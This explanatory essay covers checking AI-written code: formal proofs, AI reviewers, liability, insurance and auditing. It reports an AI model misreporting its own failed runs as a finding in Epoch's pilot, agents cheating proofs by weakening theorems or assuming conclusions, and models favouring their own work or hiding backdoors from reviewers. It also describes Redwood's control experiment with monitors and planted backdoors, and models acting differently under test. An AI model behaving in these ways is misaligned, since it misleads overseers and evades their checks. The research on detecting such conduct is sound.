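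Much office work falls between these extremes. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks and graded the results by the standards it sets for employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was studying to so little text that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced data might well have passed it. None of the six models in a later test, which included newer ones, met Epoch AI's standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

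### What a proof covers

Formal verification can check a program exactly even when there is no original to compare it with, because a proof that the program meets its written specification covers every possible input.

Take a program that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that the output must be in order, with no number smaller than the one before it. But a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same elements as the input, and even that needs care:

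| Specification | An output it allows for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| **The output is in order** | An empty list |
| **It is in order and contains the same values** | 1, 3 |
| **It is in order and contains each value the same number of times** | 1, 3, 3 (the only one allowed) |

One way to sort a list is to take the numbers one at a time and slot each into its place among those already sorted. To prove that this works, a programmer shows that, at every step, the numbers handled so far are in order and none has been lost or added. This is true at the start, before the program has handled any numbers, and putting the next number in the right place keeps it true. It is therefore still true when the program has handled the whole list, however long that is. Testing could never cover every list, since there are about 10^96 different lists of just ten 32-bit numbers.

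A proof can therefore rule out a backdoor that tests would miss, because it covers every input, including the secret trigger. But it rules out only what the specification forbids. A program could meet the last specification in the table and still email a copy of the list to a stranger or take a year to finish.

Verified programs can still be too slow. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI system that writes programs and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The system produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these solutions into Python and ran them on the problems' ordinary tests, only 6 passed, while 44 ran too slowly and 2 used too much memory. The translation may have caused some of the slowness, but the proofs did not cover speed.

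### Why nobody has to trust the proof's author

Proofs about software are long and tedious, and a person reading one could easily miss a gap. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), check them instead. The part that does the final check accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This part can be quite small, only a few hundred lines in the proof assistant HOL Light.

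Finding a proof may take an expert months, but checking each step is mechanical. The result of the check therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. The checker rejects an invalid step even if the proof comes from a model that invents facts in conversation or has a hidden aim.

Whoever writes a proof can still cheat by changing what gets proved. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways an agent might do this: weakening the theorem, leaving a placeholder where a step should be, or adding the conclusion as an assumption. The paper's system therefore fixes the theorem before the agent starts, and rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or an assumption outside an approved list.

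The checker may also have bugs, and people have found some that let false proofs through. Users can guard against this by running the proof through a second checker that somebody else wrote, much as diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler. Dafny fills in many steps automatically, which saves work, but its users have to trust a much larger program.

### What proof used to cost

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof for a small kernel called seL4. According to *PROMISE* (2026), this was the first computer-checked proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel did what its specification required. Researchers later extended the proof to show that seL4 enforces limits on which programs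 can access which information.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took roughly two person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, though nearly half of that went into tools and methods that others could reuse. At $200,000 per person-year, the proof would have cost $4 million, or around $430 per line of kernel code.

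Few companies would pay that much, especially if customers bear most of the damage when the software fails. Software also changes constantly, and each change can break part of the proof. So for decades, formal verification was technically possible for much more software than anyone was willing to pay to verify.

### How AI changed the cost

Early results with AI were modest. In 2024, the best model could complete 68% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, a new benchmark of programs with missing proof steps, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Lean was harder because users have to write more of the proof themselves. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that on a later benchmark, where models had to write both the program and the proof, the models tested solved 82% of the Dafny problems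 between them but only 27% of the Lean problems.

As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* used a theorem from seL4 to show how models struggled with proofs. Two models recognised the theorem's source, but neither produced a valid proof after about a minute of reasoning.

By July, an ordinary coding agent was doing much better when it could try repeatedly. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave Claude Code one theorem at a time from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once. A single Iris proof can take an expert hours or days. The agent wrote a proof and Rocq checked it. If the proof failed, the agent used the error message to try again, up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 theorems in the library's four core parts without human help. Earlier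 automatic systems had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted, mostly in easier material.

Iris and its human-written proofs are public, so the model may have been trained on them. The agent also proved 72 theorems that nobody had yet moved from Rocq to Lean. Prior training is less of a concern for these, though the agent could have adapted the Rocq versions.

Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, reported similarly high scores on other tests in October. Their system uses Anthropic's Fable 5, without extra training, to run many agents that divide a proof between them. It counts a task as resolved if it proves the statement or proves it false:

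| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **DafnyBench** (missing proof steps) | 68% in 2024 | 92.7% (AxDafny) |
| **VERINA** (189 small programs) | 4.9% in 2025 | 100% resolved (Ganguly and colleagues) |
| **NTP4VC** (600 statements from real software) | At most 3%, in a 2026 paper | 99.5% resolved (Ganguly and colleagues) |

Because these tests had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one, called AEGIS, from ordinary programs in the language Rust. Real programs raise problems that textbook ones avoid. For example, a program that averages two numbers by adding them and halving the total can go wrong, even though it looks correct. If both numbers are 2 billion, the total is 4 billion, which is too big for a standard 32-bit signed integer. A proof has to show that the total never exceeds the limit.

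The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements about these programs, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 84% of statements about unusual inputs but only 31% of those that set out everything a program must do, which are probably closer to what a buyer wants. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since another AI wrote them, and others might be provable with more time.

### A kernel verified in 102 days

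xv6 is a small kernel that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had Claude agents write a proof for it. They started from little more than an idea and finished in 102 days:

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | About 9,300 lines | 6,657 lines |
| **Proof** | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
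| **Work** | About 20 person-years | 102 days, two authors |
| **Subject of the proof** | Source code | Compiled program |

Even if both authors worked on nothing else, the project took less than seven person-months. The two proofs establish different things, so the ratio of about 35 to 1 is only a rough guide to how much less work a proof now takes. seL4's creators also had to invent methods that later projects could learn from.

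The xv6 proof is about 240 times as long as the code, but Rocq checks it, so people need to read the theorem and the description of the hardware but not the proof. The proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler that built the kernel. If a tampered compiler had added a backdoor that made the theorem false, the proof would have failed. The proof checker is also a compiled program, though, so someone worried about Thompson's attack would still want to check it.

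The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, even though xv6 is small and many students have studied it. But a project like this still needs a lot of expertise. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall method and many of the intermediate steps, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. A company that asked an agent to "prove our product is safe" would probably get much less.

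*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who directed a group of agents to design a chip and prove related mathematics, working in the evenings and at weekends. It argues that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but "has not, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them". Proof checkers had already made it easy to tell whether a proof could be trusted. AI adds a plentiful supply of proofs to check, which makes verification practical for software that could never have justified 20 years of work.

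### What remains unproved

The first gap is between the specification and what people want. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes programs in Dafny. On a set of 164 simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be. For those programs, Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether it solved the problem.

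The examples given to the model also lacked such a statement, so it may not have been cheating. But a manager who saw only "99.1% verified" would have been badly misled.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires each proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 15% on another. Weak specifications, faulty tests or errors in translating the programs could explain these failures, but the results don't show which was most common.

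Specifications can be tested too. One method turns the specification into a small program and gives it correct and incorrect answers. If the specification accepts an incorrect answer, as the first sorting specification would accept an empty list, it is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check and others to 1,316 verified programs that had passed their tests. Only 41% passed all the checks, so even a correct program often came with an inadequate specification. That matters if someone later changes the program and relies on the specification to catch mistakes.

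The xv6 theorem has a similar limit. It restricts what the system may print after a user types a certain command, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could rule this out by running the kernel and watching it work. They didn't prove that one program can't learn another's secrets, which a customer would also want from a kernel.

The second gap is the hardware, because a proof about a program assumes that the processor, memory and disk match a written model. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of the processor. A correct model can also leave out something an attacker can use. Attackers could learn secrets from Infineon's chips by timing a calculation, and a proof that the calculation was correct wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

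Proofs are still useful despite these gaps, though people need to be precise about what a proof establishes. Examining a two-page specification and a model of the hardware is much easier than examining a million lines of code. The same hardware model can also serve many programs, so its users can share the work of checking it. For a product with no clear specification, such as an app meant to be pleasant to use, proofs will cover parts of the program and people will need another way to judge the rest.

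### How much AI reviewers catch

Many companies use models to review code that has no specification. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, automated reviews came to cover most changes. A model can read far more code than people have time for, but its review is only a judgement, which can miss faults or report ones that don't exist.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often a model they had trained to criticise code missed bugs and how often it reported bugs that didn't exist. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same code, but it also reported more false ones. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Today's models are much more capable, so the experiment is better evidence for combining people with models than for how often current AI reviewers make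 mistakes.

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can raise more false alarms than it finds real faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and the reviewer flags 80% of these but also 10% of the sound changes. It flags 40 faulty changes and 95 sound ones. An engineer then has 135 changes to examine instead of 1,000, but about 70% of the reports are wrong, and the engineer may start to ignore them.

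Companies can reduce this problem by requiring the reviewer to supply an input that makes the program fail. Running the program on that input shows within seconds whether the fault is real, so the reviewer's claim becomes another answer that is hard to find but easy to check. This doesn't help with the 10 faults the reviewer missed, because the reviewer can't supply similar evidence that a program has no faults.

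### When reviewers share blind spots

A company could add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 20% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the reviewers are identical, they miss the same faults, so together they still miss 20%.

Real reviewers are somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of faults are invisible to every available model, and each model misses one in nine of the others, independently. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but adding more of them soon stops helping:

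| Number of reviewers | Independent | Some faults invisible to all | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **2** | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| **3** | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| **5** | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

A company that assumed independence would think that five reviewers missed one fault in 3,000, when in fact they missed one in ten.

People also miss some of the same things. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to the same specification. When the researchers ran the programs on a million test cases, several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Some parts of a problem are hard, and different people get them wrong in similar ways.

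Models seem to have this problem to a considerable degree. In Elliot Kim and colleagues' comparison, when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, 60% of the time on one set of questions. Using two models still has some value. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions and both are wrong on 12%. If their answers match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for only 7.2% of questions. A user who investigates every disagreement can therefore find most of the errors a single model would make, but has to investigate about a fifth of the questions.

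Those were questions with set answers, so shared errors could be more or less common in code review. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so adding a second model may help less as models improve. A test, a proof or a person with different experience may then help more than another model would.

### Models that prefer their own work

A model that reviews its own code may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake. It may also be biased towards its own work. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could often recognise text they had written, and that those better at recognising it favoured it more. A company that lets a model choose between its own version and an employee's may therefore get the worse one, even if it hides who wrote each.

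Using a different model as the judge should help, but only if its mistakes differ enough from those of the model it judges. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

These checks are designed to catch unintentional mistakes. If a model deliberately hid a backdoor, a copy of it reviewing the code might recognise the backdoor and not report it. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit, tested some defences in 2023 by having GPT-4 try to get faulty code past a reviewer. In one, an older, weaker model that they had more reason to trust picked out suspicious code for people to inspect. In another, a second copy of GPT-4 reviewed the code, and the researchers sometimes gave it code they knew contained a backdoor to see whether it would approve it. Both defences worked better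 than simple alternatives, though a model that could tell which backdoors the researchers had planted could report only those.

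## Making someone pay for checks: liability, insurance, audits and purchasing rules

People may skip even an easy check if they aren't the ones who would be harmed without it. Developers who downloaded the counterfeit copy of Xcode skipped a signature check that took little effort, and the malicious code ran on other people's phones.

Suppose a $20,000 check would remove a 2% chance of a $10 million failure. The check would prevent an expected loss of $200,000, but a firm that bears 5% of the loss would save only $10,000 on average, so it won't buy the check. The firm would buy it if better technology brought the price below $10,000, or if a rule made the firm bear more than 10% of the loss.

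Courts can make a firm bear a larger share of the losses it causes by ordering it to compensate its victims. Insurers can charge more to firms that don't check, and large customers can refuse to buy without evidence. The United States used several of these methods to stop steam boilers from exploding, though it took about half a century.

### How steam boilers became safer

A steam boiler holds very hot water under pressure. If its shell cracks, some of the water turns to steam almost instantly and the boiler can blow apart. According to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, American boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people.

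Many people called these boiler explosions acts of God, and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two. Owners lost a boiler and perhaps a building, but courts rarely made them compensate injured workers or their families.

Members of a discussion group in Hartford, Connecticut, proposed selling boiler inspection and insurance together. According to Munich Re, they thought insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and guarantee that the inspection was good. If an inspector missed a dangerous crack, the inspector's employer would have to pay for the explosion.

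According to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an association in Manchester, England, inspected boilers without covering losses, and in 1859 another English company became the first to add an insurance policy. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company followed in 1866, and by 1869 it had 2,500 boilers in its care. When a boiler in Providence suffered slight damage, an inspector went there at once and the company paid for the repair, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported.

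In January 1871 the inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). Some boilers probably had several defects, but as many as one in six may have been dangerous.

Insurance was voluntary, however, so owners who didn't want an inspector could go without it. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts 159 explosions in 1880, more than in a typical year of the 1850s. But there were also many more boilers by then, so the totals can't show whether inspected boilers were safer.

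In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a Hartford manager who blamed a defect "that was impossible to discover". Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but Massachusetts passed a boiler inspection law in 1907. A five-man board published detailed rules the next year. ASME formed a committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915, which most states and Canadian provinces later wrote into law, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

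Explosions became rare over the following decades, even though engineers ran boilers at higher pressures. Better steel and the switch to electric motors also deserve some of the credit. But boilers had several features that made them easier to insure and regulate than AI:

| | Steam boilers | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures** | Nobody could miss an explosion | A backdoor or a wrong answer can stay hidden for years |
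| **Who is responsible** | Usually the boiler's owner | The model's developer, the software's maker and the customer can blame each other |
| **Inspectors** | Their employer paid for what they missed | The company they examine usually pays them, whether or not they miss something |
| **Pattern of losses** | One boiler at a time | One faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once |
| **Behaviour during inspection** | The same as at other times | Possibly different, if the model recognises a test |

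### Liability for faulty software

The European Union has made it easier to identify who must pay. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a company that sells a defective program is liable for the harm it causes even if the company wasn't careless, just as the maker of a kettle is. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that a coding agent wrote the faulty line.

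An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A company can also be liable for faulty updates or missing security updates while it controls the software. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code, thinks the directive matters more to small firms that make their own programs than the EU's AI Act does.

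The directive compensates people for injuries but not for lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, and it excludes damage to property used only for work. If an app written by an agent miscalculates a patient's insulin dose, the patient can claim compensation. If Bashi AI's platform misread a loan document and a credit fund lost $5 million, the fund would have to rely on its contract. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan's clients bear the losses from the bank's own AI agent. The directive therefore gives makers of medical and household software a strong reason to check their products, but gives makers of most business software little extra reason to do so.

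A company can also escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was insufficient for anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The Hartford manager could have made this argument about the Grover boiler. AI developers can't yet rule out hidden aims in their models, so this defence might excuse the faults that are hardest to check for.

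Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill, according to Januschewsky.

The EU had planned a second directive to help people sue over AI specifically, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties disagree about reviving the directive. One Green MEP argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

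The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, applies before anyone is harmed. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. That duty began on 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, makers must also assess their products' security risks, ship them without known exploitable flaws, and fix new ones for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must also take care with components from other suppliers, including open-source ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

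The duty to report attacks could mean that fewer software failures stay secret, making them a little more like boiler explosions. But the act lets most makers assess their own products, and it largely leaves out cloud services that aren't part of a product. It also doesn't require anyone to read the code an agent writes.

### When the damage exceeds what a firm owns

A company held liable can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 article on "judgment-proof" defendants, who can't pay what a court orders.

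Suppose a company's software has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage, and a $2 million check would halve that chance. The check prevents an expected $5 million of damage, so it is worth buying. But if the company owns only $30 million, it can't lose more than that, and the check saves it an expected $1.5 million (0.05 × $30 million). It won't pay for the check unless it has at least $40 million to lose, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage.

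One remedy is to make such companies buy insurance for the full $100 million. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $10 million without the check and $5 million with it, so the company would save money by spending $2 million on the check. However, this works only if the insurer can tell whether the company checked. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way. The company then gains nothing by checking, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance could therefore make such a company less careful.

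Insurers can reduce this problem by making customers pay the first part of any loss. They also have more money and expertise than most buyers, so they may be able to verify tools that their customers can't. But insurers can't set an accurate premium for an AI model if nobody can tell how dangerous it is.

Some losses are too large for any insurer to cover. Since 1957, US law has required the owners of nuclear plants to have insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care whether the other plants are safe. The law also limits what the industry has to pay, so victims or taxpayers would bear any costs above that limit.

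Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages for AI accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a failure does $1 million of damage, but one in 100 such failures would do $10 billion, far more than the company could pay. The court could add 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, to the award. This would make the company pay in advance for disasters that might bankrupt it, though the court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

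### What insurers will cover

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

When an insurer excludes AI failures that a company's ordinary policy would otherwise have covered, the company bears more of the loss and has a reason to be careful. But a small company may be unable to pay, and its victims then get nothing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, so that everyone knows who bears the risk. They point out that cyberattacks caused similar uncertainty until the US government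 helped settle it.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford company, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer has to measure the tool's performance before selling such a policy, because otherwise nobody could tell later whether it had got worse. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% after the policy starts, the customer may be able to claim, but a single expensive mistake may not be enough.

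The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has developed a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, AIUC has joined with AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, to offer AIUC-1 and SOC 2 together, with new technical tests of the agents every quarter. Quarterly tests suit AI better than a yearly report, though a supplier may change its model several times between tests.

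Losses are much harder to insure when they happen all at once. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130, so it needs around $130 million to cover them. If the customers all use the same model, and it works or fails for all of them at once, the average is still 100 claims, but there is a 1% chance of 10,000 claims costing $10 billion. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to ordinary failures of AI products than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

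### Auditors for AI developers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor is also to assess the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee the whole process.

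The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reports in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This allows them to hire the auditors a month before they have standards to audit. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

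The accord asks auditors to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they work as it intended, and SOC 2 reports have the same limitation. The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai, who points this out, runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits and would gain from strict requirements for auditors.

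Brundage and colleagues describe a more demanding audit, in which auditors could examine a model's weights and test versions without safeguards to see what could happen if the safeguards failed. They would read incident reports and decision records, interview staff, and trace how the company had used its computing power, in case it had trained a model it hadn't mentioned. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would hold that against it.

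The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors still take much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers aim for the second level soon, and that an audit's conclusions expire when the model or its safeguards change significantly. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, which would get more business if developers followed this advice.

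There may not be enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced models. The science is also immature. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

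The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The law required them to have their pollution audited, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher.

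The researchers tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random to 233 of the factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, according to 3ie, which supports studies of development programmes. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported much more truthfully under this system, and the factories then cut their pollution.

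The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each helped. It also relied on inspectors being able to remeasure a chimney's smoke. No measurement of an AI model's aims is reliable enough to show whether the first auditor was right. A similar scheme could still work for simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay for AI audits instead of the developer. They don't recommend any one of these because there is so little evidence. They also propose an official body to inspect auditors and disqualify bad ones, as the United States has for financial audits. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body of their own to test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*,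 traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the US securities industry's self-regulator.

Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An auditor that worked equally for all six signatories and nobody else would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI auditors may need a higher limit, at least at first.

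Job prospects and access can influence an auditor, as well as money. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has published an independence standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. AEF-1 also can't stop a developer from refusing to let a critical evaluator return, a risk that METR acknowledged in its own work at Anthropic. Giving auditors a right to return would help more with this risk than requiring disclosure.

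### What large buyers can demand

A customer who spends $50,000 a year can't persuade a cloud supplier to open its records, but one offering a $100 million contract might, even if the evidence costs the supplier $2 million to prepare. Smaller customers can then use the same evidence. After the 2023 break-in at Exchange Online, Microsoft agreed under pressure from the US government to give ordinary customers more security logs at no extra charge.

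Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and insist on explicit insurance for AI risks. A purchasing rule would be easier to pass than one for the whole industry, and a supplier that didn't want an audit could still sell to other buyers. But buyers have to insist on these terms before they depend on the product. That didn't happen with GCC High, which agencies were already using while FedRAMP reviewed it.

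Buyers can also demand the wrong thing. US government purchasing rules once required suppliers of Dual EC to keep the NSA's suspicious constants to get a certificate. In 2022 the government told agencies to collect signed statements that their software suppliers followed secure practices. It dropped that general requirement in January 2026, saying it had put compliance ahead of real security. A careless supplier can sign a form as easily as a careful one, so the signature does little to help buyers tell them apart. Buyers learn more from evidence that a bad supplier would struggle to produce, such as a proof that the buyer can check or a successful test on the buyer's own data.

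### Small firms, box-ticking and foreign rivals

A $100,000 audit costs 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $1 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $1 million. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might abandon a product rather than pay for even a basic audit. Requiring audits can therefore protect large companies, which can afford them, from smaller competitors. Governments could exempt small firms, but a firm like Bashi AI, with three engineers, can handle very sensitive documents. It would make more sense to base the requirements on how much damage a product could do.

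Too much liability can also be harmful. A hospital that adopts a new diagnostic tool bears the cost of its failures, while other hospitals learn from the results for free. If it has to pay for every mistake the tool makes, it may keep using doctors who make more mistakes than the tool does. This is a good reason to limit liability for careful, reversible trials with published results, but not for a hospital that adopts a tool everywhere at once and hides the tool's failures.

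Companies may also learn to satisfy the auditor without making anything safer, as Delve's clients allegedly did. Boiler inspectors could measure a crack or raise the water pressure to see whether the shell held, so an owner could hardly pass with a weak boiler. A check that a company has a safety policy is much easier to pass without improving anything. If auditors always use the same tests for AI models, developers may train their models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep some tests private and choose their own methods, although this makes it harder for outsiders to check the auditors.

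Rivals in other countries are the hardest to hold to the same checks. The accord covers six American companies, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before their release. If a rule required one firm in the two-firm game to check while its rival was free to rush, outsiders would be safer than if both rushed. But the careful firm would lose customers and have a strong reason to lobby against the rule.

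Product laws avoid some of this problem by applying wherever a company sells its product. A Chinese supplier that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and a European company that builds a free Chinese model into its own product is liable for the result. Boiler laws could work state by state because an exploding boiler harmed the people near it. A model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory has no foreign customers, so foreign product laws and courts don't reach it, but it could do damage anywhere if it escapes control.
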